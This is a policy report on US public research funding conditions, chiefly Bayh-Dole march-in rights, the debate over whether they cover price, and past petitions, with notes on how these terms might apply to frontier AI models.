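# Public Research Funding Conditions and Frontier AI: March-in Rights, Access Clauses and Benefit-Sharing

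## What does a public funder get in return for research money?

Public research funding conditions are the terms that a government or foundation attaches to its research money. Some cover how the work is run, such as deadlines and accounts, while others cover who owns any resulting invention, who else may use it, how much users pay and whether the funder gets a share of the income. In the United States most of these terms come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, and most of the experience with them comes from medicine. They also matter for artificial intelligence, because public money has paid for part of the research behind it. A funder that kept rights over the results might have some say in who benefits from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and who controls them.

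Grants from the US health and defence departments supported the University of California research that led to Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug. That research produced three patents. The drug could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). One person GAO interviewed put the price in other high-income countries at $30,000 to $57,000.

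In *Public Research and Private Development*, the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg (1996) described the complaint in such cases that the public pays twice, first through taxes for the research and then through monopoly prices for the product. She added that society normally accepts temporarily high prices on patented products so that inventors will risk their own money on the next invention. This reason is much weaker, she argued, if taxpayers have already carried the risk.

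Defenders of the system answer that most of the cost of a new product comes after the invention. The Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* (2012) puts research at about a quarter of the cost of bringing a new product to market. Most drugs also fail in development, with fewer than 14% getting through clinical trials to approval, according to *Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On this view, the second payment is for development, which the grant never covered. An AI developer can make the same argument, since it pays for computing power long after the academic research is over. The argument is fair, but it leaves open how much of a given price pays for development. Outsiders can seldom check, because US funders do not make companies disclose what they invested after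 the public money ran out (So, Sampat and colleagues, *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?*, 2008).

### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and licences

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention until 20 years after filing. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. Copyright covers a particular expression, such as a text, a picture or a program's code, but not the underlying idea. It arises without an application and usually lasts far longer than a patent. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. The law protects the owner against theft of the secret, but not against a rival who works it out independently.

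Owners let others use their inventions through licences. Under an exclusive licence, only one company may use the invention, in a given field or altogether, so it can price its product without competition from others using the same invention. Under non-exclusive licences, the owner can admit any number of competing firms. Some very successful inventions did without exclusivity, although it is the usual argument for patenting public research. Stanford and the University of California, for example, granted non-exclusive licences to the Cohen-Boyer patents on recombinant DNA, a founding technique of biotechnology. So and colleagues cite reports that those patents led to 2,442 new products and earned the universities $255 million in licence income. They doubt that the patents were needed, since industry was adopting the technique anyway.

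Patents matter more in some industries than in others. A chemist can analyse a pill and copy it, so drug companies depend on patents. In semiconductors and aerospace, the Congressional Research Service reports, secrecy and a head start over competitors have mattered more than patents. GAO cites one researcher's estimate that only half of the firms that do research patent their innovations. These differences between industries are the main reason to be cautious about applying evidence from medicine to AI, which in this respect looks much more like semiconductors than like drugs.

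### The parts of a frontier model

The law does not treat all parts of a frontier model the same way. The table gives the usual position in the industry, though some developers depart from it and some of the law is unsettled.

| Part | What it is | What usually protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The procedures and design choices that turn data into a model | Secrecy, with patents on some methods; nothing, if the researchers published without a patent |
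| Code | The software that prepares the data, trains the model and runs it | Copyright, plus secrecy unless the developer releases it |
| Data | Text, images, recordings and examples made for training | Copyright in the separate works, which often belongs to outsiders; secrecy for the developer's own selection and additions |
| Weights | The numbers the model learns in training | Secrecy and contract; lawyers disagree about copyright |
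| Computing power | Chips, data centres and the electricity to run them | Ordinary ownership or a rental contract |

The weights are the part that most resembles a finished product, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download under a stated licence. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access over the internet.

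Bayh-Dole applies to inventions. The regulation, as given in *Bayh-Dole Regulations* from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines an invention as something that "is or may be patentable" or that patent law otherwise protects. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 129,643 US patents from applications filed between 2000 and 2024 that disclosed federal support, and 13,720 of them involved computer technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that about 3% of AI patents in 2020 were Bayh-Dole patents, though the share had once been higher. Patent counts are a poor guide to AI because developers keep so much of their work secret. They also don't show whether a set of model weights could ever count as an invention.

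### The bargain of 1980

Before 1980, who owned a patent from government-funded research depended on which agency had paid for it, and Congress counted 26 different agency policies. Thomas Woodson's *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (2026), an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, repeats the popular but mistaken account that the government owned everything it paid for. In *The Government Patent Register*, Gross and Sampat digitised the card index in which the Patent Office had recorded the government's patent interests since 1944, and found two broad approaches. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation generally let contractors keep title, meaning ownership of the patent, and took a free licence for the government. The Atomic Energy Commission and the departments for agriculture, the interior and health took title. Defense paid for most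 of the patents, so contractors owned most of them from 1930 to 1960, and the government's share passed half only in the 1960s.

The licence approach dates from the Second World War. The wartime research office at first claimed title to whatever its contractors invented. Some firms objected, and in 1941 the office introduced a clause that left them the patents and gave the government a royalty-free licence for the war. Critics complained even then that this gave away the results of publicly funded research.

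The Bayh-Dole Act made the licence approach the single default for universities, other nonprofit organisations and small businesses. It covers subject inventions, which are those the recipient conceived, or first made to work, under a federal funding agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, the recipient must disclose the invention to the agency, and then has two years to decide whether to keep title. If it keeps title, it must apply for a patent and state in the application that the government supported the work and has rights in the invention. If it misses a step, the government may take title. A university that earns royalties must share them with the inventor and spend what remains after expenses on research or education.

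In exchange, the government kept a licence to use the invention, or have others use it on its behalf, anywhere in the world without payment. It also kept the march-in right, the power to make the owner license someone else, on grounds such as failure to bring the invention into use or an unmet health need. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* and the section after it, a company that wants the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States must agree to manufacture it substantially there, unless the agency waives this requirement.

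These rights cover only the subject invention. An agency that wants the power to make a university or small firm license its other inventions needs a written justification signed by the head of the agency. This limit could matter a good deal for a product that combines a few publicly funded inventions with many private ones.

Recipients do not always take the title that the Act offers them. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) reports that recipients kept title to about 56% of the inventions disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and declined it for 21%, with most of the rest still under evaluation. Low commercial potential was the reason in 72% of the cases where they declined.

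### The 28,000 patents

Supporters of the Act told Congress that the government owned some 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them, so public ownership left inventions unused. This figure did the most to win support for the Act, and people still use it to make the same argument. CSIS says that as late as 1978 the government had licensed fewer than 5% of its 30,000 patents, and blames its habit of offering only non-exclusive licences.

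Eisenberg checked the original source, a federal report on fiscal year 1976. Of 28,021 patents, 17,632 (63%) came from the Department of Defense, whose contractors could generally have had title if they had asked. The government was therefore left largely with patents the contractors had turned down, so it is unsurprising that the department had licensed only 282 of them. The health department, which was more reluctant to give up title, held only 325 patents but had licensed 75 of them (23%). Licence counts also miss a lot of use, because companies commonly used government patents without asking for a licence.

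The 5% figure is therefore very weak evidence of what public ownership does to a good invention. As So and colleagues note, most of the 28,000 patents also came from research by companies, while the Act at first dealt with universities and small firms. The health department's 23% is better evidence, but it rests on a few hundred patents in one field, and nobody knows how many of those inventions would have reached the market under private title. The statistical argument was weak, but the argument that a company needs some exclusivity before it spends heavily on development does not depend on it and may well hold for drugs.

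### How large companies came in

The Act left out large companies for tactical reasons. According to Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *Universities*, its advocates wanted contractors of every size to own their inventions, but Congress had objected for decades to giving powerful firms monopolies at the taxpayer's expense. A Senate aide told a reporter that the bill would have had no chance if it had included large businesses.

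The exclusion lasted just over two years. On 18 February 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat all research contractors in substantially the same way, as far as the law allowed. His memorandum, in the Reagan Library's *Government Patent Policy* (1983), also let agencies waive the government's rights in awards outside the Act if they judged that the public interest required it. Congress endorsed the policy in an inconspicuous 1984 amendment but narrowed the waiver. Every funding agreement, with a firm of any size, must contain the government use licence and the march-in right. The amendment did not include domestic manufacture in these mandatory terms. The current regulation, in the eCFR (the official online edition of federal regulations), covers business firms "regardless of size", apart from special statutes for NASA and the Department of Energy.

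A large AI developer with an ordinary federal research contract would therefore have to give the government both rights over any subject invention. If the agency instead uses an "other transaction", a type of agreement that falls outside the Act, the intellectual property terms are open to negotiation.

### Six kinds of condition

Funders elsewhere, and American agencies outside the Act, have used a wider set of terms. They come in six kinds.

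- Government use: the state may use the result, or have a contractor use it on the state's behalf, without paying royalties.
- March-in: the funding agency may require the owner to license the result to someone else, or may grant that licence itself.
- Price or access: the recipient promises to supply named users at a stated price or on stated terms.
- Revenue share or equity: the funder receives part of the income from the result, or a stake in the company that sells it.
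- Openness: the recipient must publish the result, or release it under a licence that lets anyone use it.
- Domestic manufacture: the company must make the resulting products mainly in the funding country.

The Bayh-Dole Act has provisions on government use, march-in and domestic manufacture. Woodson writes that the Senate passed a version that would also have let the government recoup money from very profitable inventions, but the final law left this out. The law does require contractors that run government-owned laboratories to pay the Treasury 15% of any net licensing income above 5% of the laboratory's annual budget. The Act sets no price, but it refers to making inventions available "on reasonable terms", and people have argued for decades about whether those words cover price. It leans away from openness because it assumes that somebody should usually own the result.

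The six also differ in what they give the holder. A right to benefit gives its holder a share of a result's value, as money, cheaper access or free use. A right to control lets its holder decide who may use the result, for what purposes, and when to change or withdraw it. A treasury that collects a tenth of a model's revenue has no say over who uses the model. A government use licence lets the state use an invention but not stop others from using it, and a price promise leaves every other decision with the owner. March-in goes further because the agency can end a monopoly, although the original owner may carry on as before. An equity stake can provide either benefit or control, depending on whether the shares carry votes. Openness takes exclusive control away from the developer without giving it to the funder, because nobody can recall the copies once a model's weights are public.

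With the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, the difference between rights to an invention and control over the product hardly mattered, because patients wanted the same pill for less money. But the company that runs a frontier model continues to decide after the sale what the model will do and for whom, and can change it overnight. A state could hold a free licence to a patented training method and a share of the profits and still have no say in those decisions.

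## How does march-in work, and does it cover price?

No agency has ever used the march-in right, so no court has interpreted it, and most of the argument about what it allows is over the wording of the law.

Under the U.S. Code, the funding agency can require the patent owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to a "responsible applicant" on terms that are "reasonable under the circumstances". The new licence may be exclusive or non-exclusive, in any field of use. The agency can grant the licence itself only if the owner or company refuses.

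After march-in, the owner keeps the patent and can still enforce it against everyone except the new licensee, who would presumably pay a royalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. The report also distinguishes march-in from the government's older power to use any US patent, whoever paid for the research, and compensate the owner afterwards. That power covers only use by the government or its contractors, while march-in can let a competing company sell in the ordinary market. The competitor gets permission to use the invention, but the statute does not require the owner to share its know-how.

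### The procedure

Anyone may urge an agency to march in, and an agency can also start on its own initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024). The regulation in the eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights* sets out the steps that follow.

1. **Consultation.** The agency writes to the owner, asking for information and an informal discussion. If the owner does not answer within 30 days, the agency may go ahead without it. After a discussion, the agency has 120 days to open formal proceedings or tell the owner in writing that it will not.
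2. **Notice.** The agency opens the proceedings with a written notice that gives its reasons and names the fields of use in which it may require a licence. The owner has 30 days to object.
3. **Fact-finding.** If the objection raises a genuine dispute over important facts, an official investigates. The owner may bring a lawyer, submit documents, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses.
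4. **Decision.** The official sends findings and a recommendation to the head of the agency. Both sides have 30 days to submit written arguments, and the owner can ask for an oral hearing. The head of the agency or a delegate then decides, and must consider whether march-in would fit the aims of the Act.

The agency must announce its decision within 90 days of the fact-finding or the oral hearing, whichever ends later. If it misses the deadline, the case lapses and the agency cannot march in again on the same facts and reasons. The fixed periods before a decision total about nine months if used in full, plus the time for fact-finding, which has no limit. The agency may drop the case at any point.

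Agencies can add their own procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the General Counsel of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, both appoints the fact-finding panel and makes the decision.

The procedure protects the invention's owner far better than the petitioner who asked for march-in. The petitioner has no formal part in the proceedings, and the public, including companies that want the licence, cannot attend any part of a hearing that deals with the owner's efforts to use the invention. In a 2023 draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, described all portions of a proceeding as closed. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that has petitioned for march-in on several drugs, objected that this conflicts with both the statute and the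 regulation. It is right about the regulation, which closes a hearing only for evidence about use of the invention.

The owner, the inventor or an exclusive licensee can appeal a march-in decision within 60 days to the US Court of Federal Claims, which reviews the agency's record and may uphold, change or reverse the decision or send it back. The Act provides no such appeal for a petitioner whose request the agency has rejected.

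The statute and the regulation differ on whether a march-in order can take effect during an appeal. The U.S. Code suspends the order if the agency acted because the owner had failed to develop the invention or because a federal regulation required its use. Orders based on health and safety or on domestic manufacture can take effect at once. Under the eCFR version, any decision against the owner waits until the appeals are over, and the owner could appeal as far as the Supreme Court. This difference matters most in an emergency, when the licence might arrive after the need has passed. Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, criticised the long delays as inconsistent with grounds for march-in that depend on speed.

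### The four grounds

An agency can march in only if it finds that at least one of four grounds applies. Most of the examples below come from the eight hypothetical cases in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023), which contained the draft.

**Practical application.** An agency can march in if the owner has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into use and is not expected to within a reasonable time. In NIST's example, a company takes an exclusive licence to a university's psoriasis compound, then wins approval for its own, different treatment and stops work on the compound. That could justify march-in unless the company had a good reason, such as poor trial results. Slow progress alone is not enough. NIST also describes a start-up that has worked on 3-D printing for several years without selling anything. A large construction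 company asks for its patents, arguing that it could reach the market sooner. NIST leans against march-in because the start-up is still developing the technology and raising money.

**Health or safety.** An agency can march in if the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need. For example, a flood might close the only factory that makes an antibody for a rare disease, with no date for reopening. March-in would help only if another manufacturer could start production before the factory reopened, so the agency would look for one before acting.

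**Public use required by regulation.** This ground applies when a federal regulation requires the public to use an invention and the owner is not making it reasonably available. In NIST's example, the government requires every new car to carry a transceiver that exchanges safety messages with other cars. A contractor owns an essential part of the technology, developed with public money, but refuses to license it to any carmaker and cannot supply them all itself. A regulation requiring AI developers to mark their models' output with a particular patented watermark could create the same problem.

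**Domestic manufacture.** An agency can march in if an exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture substantially in the United States, or if the owner never obtained that promise and the agency has not waived the requirement. In NIST's example, a university licenses an Alzheimer's drug to a Swiss company without requiring the promise, and the company makes the drug only in Switzerland. Some Department of Energy agreements contain a stronger remedy, requiring a contractor that breaks the domestic manufacturing terms to hand over title to the invention if the department asks. It is hard to say what substantial manufacture would mean for an AI model trained in one country and run in another.

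Two of the grounds are older than the Act. A 1963 Kennedy administration policy let the government require licences for health needs or for public use under a regulation. Unlike the Act's list, the policy also covered "other public purposes stipulated in the contract", so an agency could add its own grounds.

### Whether "reasonable terms" include price

The march-in provision does not mention price, so the argument that it covers price depends on a definition elsewhere in the Act. An agency may march in if the owner has not taken effective steps towards "practical application", which the Act defines as use of the invention under conditions that make its benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". If price is one of those terms, a company that charges an unreasonable price has not achieved practical application, even if every pharmacy stocks the product.

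Peter Arno and Michael Davis (2001) made this argument prominent in *Why Don't We Enforce Existing Drug Price Controls?*, which claimed that the Bayh-Dole Act had contained "a powerful price-control clause since its enactment", so lower drug prices needed no new law. They repeated the case in the *Washington Post* the following year. Birch Bayh and Robert Dole, the former senators who had sponsored the Act, replied there that it "did not intend that government set prices on resulting products". They said they had deliberately left out any reference to a reasonable price, to draw companies into research with public institutions. Research!America, an advocacy group that opposes price-based march-in, quotes this passage in its *1980 Bayh-Dole Act Frequently Asked Questions* as evidence of what Congress meant.

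The letter has weaknesses as evidence. The senators wrote it more than 20 years after Congress passed the Act, and courts usually give little weight to legislators' later accounts of what a law meant. The statute lists four grounds for march-in, which adds a licence without revoking the existing one, but the senators described it as a power to revoke licences, available only when a company had failed to commercialise an invention. Bayh may not have been consistent either. According to *Comments of James Love of Knowledge Ecology International*, Bayh made a case similar to Arno and Davis's in a 1997 dispute over a medical device.

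*Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024), sent to NIST by a group of patent specialists that included former judges, makes a fuller legal argument against treating price as a ground for march-in. The group pointed out that when Congress wants officials to control prices, it uses the word "price", as it did in the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942. They argued that an agency cannot add a fifth ground to the march-in provision, which lists four specific grounds and has no general clause. They also argued that the Act is meant to attract private investment, and that the threat of a compulsory licence over price would drive investors away.

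Supporters of the price reading are interpreting one of the four existing grounds, so the objection that price would be a fifth ground does not settle the matter. The comparison with wartime price control does not quite fit either, because an agency that marches in lets in a competitor rather than setting a price, and the price falls only if the competitor charges less.

If putting a product on sale were enough to meet the definition, the words "on reasonable terms" would add nothing to "available to the public". The march-in provision itself requires the "terms" of a compulsory licence to be reasonable, and those terms clearly include the royalty, so it would be odd if the same word excluded money in the definition. The Act's statement of purpose also includes protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions", which suggests that Congress was worried about more than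 inventions going unused.

The best textual argument that march-in does not cover price rests on the words "effective steps". They suggest the provision is aimed at owners who let inventions lie idle, and a company that has spent years developing and selling a product has taken steps in any ordinary sense. Congress also set no standard for judging whether a price is reasonable, and it probably would have if it had expected agencies to judge prices regularly. Agencies have read the law this way in practice. The National Institutes of Health has consistently held that price alone does not justify march-in while a product is on the market and available to patients.

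The text therefore seems to allow an agency to consider price, at least where a price is so high that it keeps most intended users away. It does not support treating every high price as a failure of practical application, since the Act relies on the higher prices that patents allow. Even on the broadest reading, the Act permits an agency to march in but does not require it to.

Other ways to influence price are less disputed. *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act and the Folly of Price Controls* argues that march-in cannot cover price and that price conditions are bad economics, but accepts that other provisions of the Act let the National Institutes of Health write affordability conditions into its grant agreements and licences. A funder that wants to influence the price of an AI system would be on firmer legal ground with such a condition than with march-in.

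For frontier AI, terms other than price may matter more. If "reasonable terms" has a broad meaning, an agency could also ask whether a developer's limits on who may use a model, and for what, are reasonable. Withholding a product from the public entirely is closer to the ordinary case of non-use, where price is irrelevant. Either argument would require a subject invention that is essential to the model.

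### The 2023 draft guidance

Government policy on price has changed with each administration. In 2018 NIST proposed to make clear that agencies should not use march-in to control market prices. In January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, it proposed a rule barring agencies from marching in "exclusively" because of the owner's pricing decisions. The proposal drew more than 81,000 comments, and President Biden directed NIST by executive order to consider dropping the provision. NIST dropped it in March 2023.

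That December, NIST published the draft guidance for comment. Officials from ten agencies had worked on it for a year. An agency following the guidance would ask whether the Act applies to the invention, whether one of the four grounds exists, and whether march-in would serve the aims of the Act. Price can count under two of the grounds:

- Under practical application, the agency may consider whether the price or other terms are unreasonable, for example because a high price has limited the product to a narrow group of customers.
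- Under health or safety, it may consider whether the owner is exploiting a need to charge a price that is "extreme and unjustified". A sudden rise after a disaster is the obvious case, but the starting price can count as well.

Only two of NIST's eight scenarios discuss price, and both describe emergencies. In one, the price of a water filter rises by 1,000% in three months after researchers link a pesticide in well water to childhood cancer. In the other, a company raises the price of its face masks by 400% during a pandemic. None of the three scenarios about drugs mentions price, although drug prices had dominated the debate. The draft doesn't define an unreasonable price or explain how to identify one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the director of Knowledge Ecology International complained that NIST should have used drug prices in other countries as a benchmark.

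Under the draft, agencies should also consider whether march-in would work, including how long the patent has left, whether another company is ready to make the product and whether that company would need other patents too. If only one of several necessary patents came from public money, NIST wrote, this "likely weighs against march-in". To keep the scenarios simple, NIST assumed that each product needed only publicly funded inventions. Such products are rare even among drugs. GAO cites a study of the 883 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved from 1985 to 2022. Only 18 (2%) had federal support disclosed in all their patents. GAO found no similar count for products in other industries.

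NIST defined a "product" to include a service that requires the use of the invention, so the guidance would still apply if a company sold access to a model instead of the model itself. In its car transceiver example, NIST also noted that march-in makes less sense if better technology will probably arrive within the year. Leading AI developers often replace their models in less than a year, so the nine months of fixed deadlines would usually be too slow for a complaint about one model. A patent on a method that many successive models use would be a more realistic target.

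### The response, and the position in 2026

NIST received 51,762 comments for or against the draft, from 29,202 people and organisations. GAO counted 47,337 of the comments (about 91%) in favour, most of them from people worried about drug prices. All 52 comments from universities were against the draft. Most of these universities expected companies to become less willing to license publicly funded inventions, and 32 mentioned a possible loss of licensing income. In 27 comments, universities warned that the effects would reach well beyond drugs.

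Neither count helps much in judging the draft. Public support shows that many people want cheaper medicines, but it is little evidence of what a definition in patent law means or of the effect on investment. Universities know the licensing market firsthand but have money at stake. Since no agency has marched in, neither side could point to a case in which price-based march-in had lowered a price or driven away an investor.

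Government officials were also divided. Some at agencies that had helped write the draft told GAO they opposed including price because they feared it would hinder commercialisation. NIST revised the text after the public comments and again in August 2024, but never issued a final version. As of December 2025, it had no timeline for doing so. It told GAO that agencies and outside groups had not reached enough consensus, and that it had to consider the new administration's priorities.

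The guidance was still delayed after GAO published its findings in February 2026. UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines), which campaigns for affordable medicines, criticised the "continued stalling". A month after GAO's report, the law firm Jones Day wrote in *Unintended Consequences* that the Trump administration did not appear to share its predecessor's interest in using march-in to influence prices, though it had threatened Harvard University with march-in for other purposes. On 13 July 2026, the eCFR still showed the March 2023 text of the regulation, which does not mention price. Even final guidance would not have the force of law, so an agency could ignore it and a court would still have to decide what "reasonable terms" means.

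## How often has march-in been used, and what do forced licences do?

US agencies have received about a dozen requests to march in since 1980, according to GAO, and have never granted one. Nacht's *For Forty-Four Years, the Federal Government Has Declined to Exercise March-In Rights* counts seven requests, all to NIH, but leaves out petitions to other agencies. *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, a list by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), includes two petitions to the Department of Energy and one to the Army. KEI campaigns for march-in and filed some of the requests itself, so its list is more reliable on dates and documents than on what the cases achieved.

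The table combines the requests that these three sources describe.

| Year | Product | Agency | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Ceprate, a device for separating stem cells | NIH | A patent owner was trying to stop sales of a rival device | Refused |
| 1999 | A method of staining chromosomes for genetic tests | Energy | An exclusive licence shut out a competitor | The companies settled and the competitor got a licence |
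| 2002 | A blood test for types of lipoprotein | Energy | A conflict of interest in the choice of licensee | No march-in |
| 2004 | Norvir, for HIV | NIH | A 400% price rise | Refused |
| 2004 | Xalatan, for glaucoma | NIH | A US price two to five times that in other rich countries | Refused |
| 2010 | Fabrazyme, for Fabry disease | NIH | A shortage | Refused |
| 2012 | Norvir | NIH | Higher prices in the US than abroad | Refused in 2013 |
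| 2016 | Xtandi, for prostate cancer | NIH and Defense | Price | Refused |
| 2017 | Zinbryta, for multiple sclerosis | Health | Price | No march-in; the drug later left the market over safety |
| 2019 | Xtandi | Army | Price | Refused |
| 2020 | Remdesivir, for COVID-19 | Health | Price and supply | No march-in |
| 2021 | Xtandi | Health | Price | Refused in 2023 |

All twelve concern medicine. Nobody appears to have asked an agency to march in on software, chips or any other computing technology, so the decisions are only an indirect guide to how an agency would treat a request about AI.

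### Four refusals

CellPro, a small company in Washington State, made Ceprate, a device that separated stem cells from bone marrow for cancer patients who needed transplants. Johns Hopkins University held patents on a way of doing this, developed with NIH money, and the medical company Baxter had licensed the rights. In March 1997 a jury found that CellPro had infringed the patents, and that month CellPro asked NIH to march in. Its lawyers included Birch Bayh, the Act's co-sponsor. The request had some merit because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Ceprate but not Baxter's device, so a ban on Ceprate would have left American patients with neither device.

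In August 1997 Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, refused to march in. He found that Hopkins and Baxter had taken effective steps to bring the invention into use, since Baxter was selling its device in Europe and seeking approval in the United States. He also found no unmet health need, because Ceprate could stay on sale until the FDA approved the competing device. CellPro went bankrupt the following year. KEI blames the refusal, though the infringement judgment would have hurt the company badly anyway. The decision made the practical application ground easy for owners to satisfy, since Baxter did so without an approved product in the United States, whose taxpayers had funded the research.

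The Norvir case was about price. Small doses of the drug make other HIV drugs work better, including those of rival companies. In December 2003 its maker, Abbott, raised the price by 400% but did not raise the price of its own combination pill. Essential Inventions, a nonprofit that wanted to supply cheap generic drugs, asked NIH in January 2004 to license other manufacturers. It proposed that they pay Abbott a 5% royalty and contribute to a research fund, to answer the objection that cheaper copies would reduce funding for future research.

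NIH held a public hearing, the only one in any march-in case up to then, at which Bayh spoke for Abbott. Nacht reports that NIH refused the petition that summer, calling march-in an "extraordinary remedy" that was unsuitable for controlling prices. The director, Elias Zerhouni, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission look into any harm to competition and said that drug pricing was a matter for Congress. In September he gave a similar answer on Xalatan, finding that "reasonable terms" did not mean the price charged in other countries and that Pfizer had achieved practical application because it made the drug and patients used it. In 2012 a group of organisations tried again on Norvir, asking for a general rule against charging Americans more than patients in other rich countries. NIH refused in November 2013 for much the same reasons. Under these decisions, the price argument for march-in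 has almost no force once a drug is on sale.

The Fabrazyme petition relied on the health ground and had the strongest factual case. Fabry disease is an inherited disorder that can destroy the kidneys and heart, and Fabrazyme was the only treatment the FDA had approved. After a virus contaminated Genzyme's Boston plant in 2009, the company rationed the drug. Three people petitioned in August 2010 for an open licence to the patents, which belonged to Mount Sinai's medical school in New York. According to KEI, several American patients became ill because of the shortage and one died.

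NIH refused that December because a licence would not have produced any medicine in time. A new manufacturer would have needed years to complete clinical trials and get FDA approval, and Genzyme expected to restore supplies in 2011. Shire already sold a similar drug in Europe, but Genzyme had an exclusive right to the American market under the Orphan Drug Act, which rewards companies for treating rare diseases. Marching in on the patents would not have removed that right. The refusal was reasonable on these facts, but it shows that the health ground can do little in a sudden shortage unless someone else is ready to supply the product.

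KEI and a patients' group petitioned for march-in on Xtandi in January 2016. In April a Canadian company, Biolyse Pharma, offered to sell a generic version to Medicare and other federal programmes for $3 a pill, about 95% below what Medicare was paying. NIH refused the petition in June, pointing out that patients could readily get the drug. The petitioners appealed to the health secretary, but Francis Collins, the NIH director who had made the original decision, rejected the appeal. Two patients petitioned the Army in 2019, and another request went to the health department in 2021.

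When the health department refused in March 2023, it again relied on the drug's wide availability. It added that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the length of the proceedings and the time left on the patents. The government's own delay had contributed to this second reason, because seven years had passed since the first request. The department did not need to decide whether a price could ever be unreasonable. By then, officials were starting work on the guidance that became the NIST draft.

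In August 2020 the attorneys general of 34 states unsuccessfully asked the government to use march-in rights to increase the supply of remdesivir and lower its price, which was $3,120 for privately insured patients. By one estimate, federal agencies had put $70 million into the drug. Nacht thinks a court would probably have found no right to march in, because Gilead had created the compound about a decade earlier and the public money paid for later work such as clinical trials. The government might also lack march-in rights over an AI system if public money paid for testing or deploying it but the developer already owned the inventions.

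### Does the threat work without a licence?

Defenders of march-in say the power can be useful even if nobody exercises it. Several people told GAO that the right is valuable as leverage, and KEI links several of the refused requests to concessions. Abbott reversed the Norvir price increase for federal programmes, which covered roughly 70% of patients on HIV drugs. Hopkins could not enforce an injunction against Ceprate until the FDA approved Baxter's device. NIH kept watching the Fabrazyme shortage after its refusal, and in KEI's account, NIH made Mount Sinai stop trying to block Shire's sales in Europe. In the chromosome-staining case, the Department of Energy spent 30 months on fact-finding before the competitor, Ventana, settled and obtained its licence.

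Outside drug pricing, supporters of march-in most often cite the 2001 agreement on stem cells. That August, President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation held broad patents on such cells, and its subsidiary WiCell distributed some of the lines. On 5 September WiCell signed an agreement with the US Public Health Service that let government scientists use its cells for non-commercial research, and it offered similar terms to outside scientists with NIH grants. KEI says the health department used its march-in authority as leverage to get an open licence.

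This claim is hard to confirm. The department never opened a march-in proceeding, and it had other leverage. It already held a government use licence, which Varmus had described in 1999 as generally covering research. The new policy was also about to make NIH a major funder of work on the few eligible cell lines, so WiCell had a good reason to reach terms quickly. The agreement was also narrower than "open licence" suggests, since companies still had to negotiate for commercial rights.

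*Do March-In Rights Ensure Access to Medical Products Arising From Federally Funded Research?* (Treasure, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2015) reviews the Act's legislative history and five petitions that NIH considered in full, and draws on interviews with 12 experts. The experts disagreed on whether the refusal of every petition showed a system working as intended or one in need of reform. The paper concludes that march-in rights can extract minor concessions and may lead universities to choose licensees who are more likely to develop an invention, but are unlikely to lower prices. The interviews cannot establish what companies would have done without the threat of march-in, though they can show how people in the field understand it.

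When Abbott limited its Norvir price increase, it faced a boycott by AIDS doctors and an antitrust suit as well as a march-in petition. To learn whether a petition caused a concession, a researcher would need internal records showing why the company made it, or a comparison with similar companies under the same public pressure whose patents did not come from federally funded research. The timing of concessions could also help. If companies concede because they think an agency might use march-in, concessions should become rarer as agencies refuse more petitions. KEI reports no concessions on Xtandi, which fits, but a dozen cases are too few to prove it.

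The evidence supports modest leverage at most. The concessions that KEI lists mostly concern who may sell a product or on what terms, and each followed a complaint about a specific product.

### The Harvard letter

On 8 August 2025 the government itself threatened to use march-in rights. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to Harvard's president that the university was in breach of its obligations over federally funded research, and published the letter on X. The administration had frozen billions of dollars of Harvard's research money that spring, after the university rejected demands about its governance, admissions and handling of campus protests, and Harvard was suing to get the money back.

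The letter announced an immediate review. According to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, the letter alleged that Harvard had failed to disclose inventions and claim title to them on time, to respect the preference for American industry, and to take effective steps towards practical application. Patel and Yoon report in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents* that Lutnick did not name any patent involved in the alleged breaches. He gave Harvard four weeks, until 5 September, to list every patent that came from federal grants, with its current use and licensing terms, and to prove that it had complied.

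The letter threatened two remedies. March-in would have let Harvard keep its patents but added licensees. Taking title would have made the government the owner, able to choose licensees and collect any royalties. Taking title is more drastic but in principle easier, because the agency has to prove only that the recipient missed a required step, not any of the four march-in grounds. According to the law firm WSGR, these steps include telling the agency about an invention within two months of the inventor's report to the university and filing a patent application within a year of electing to keep title.

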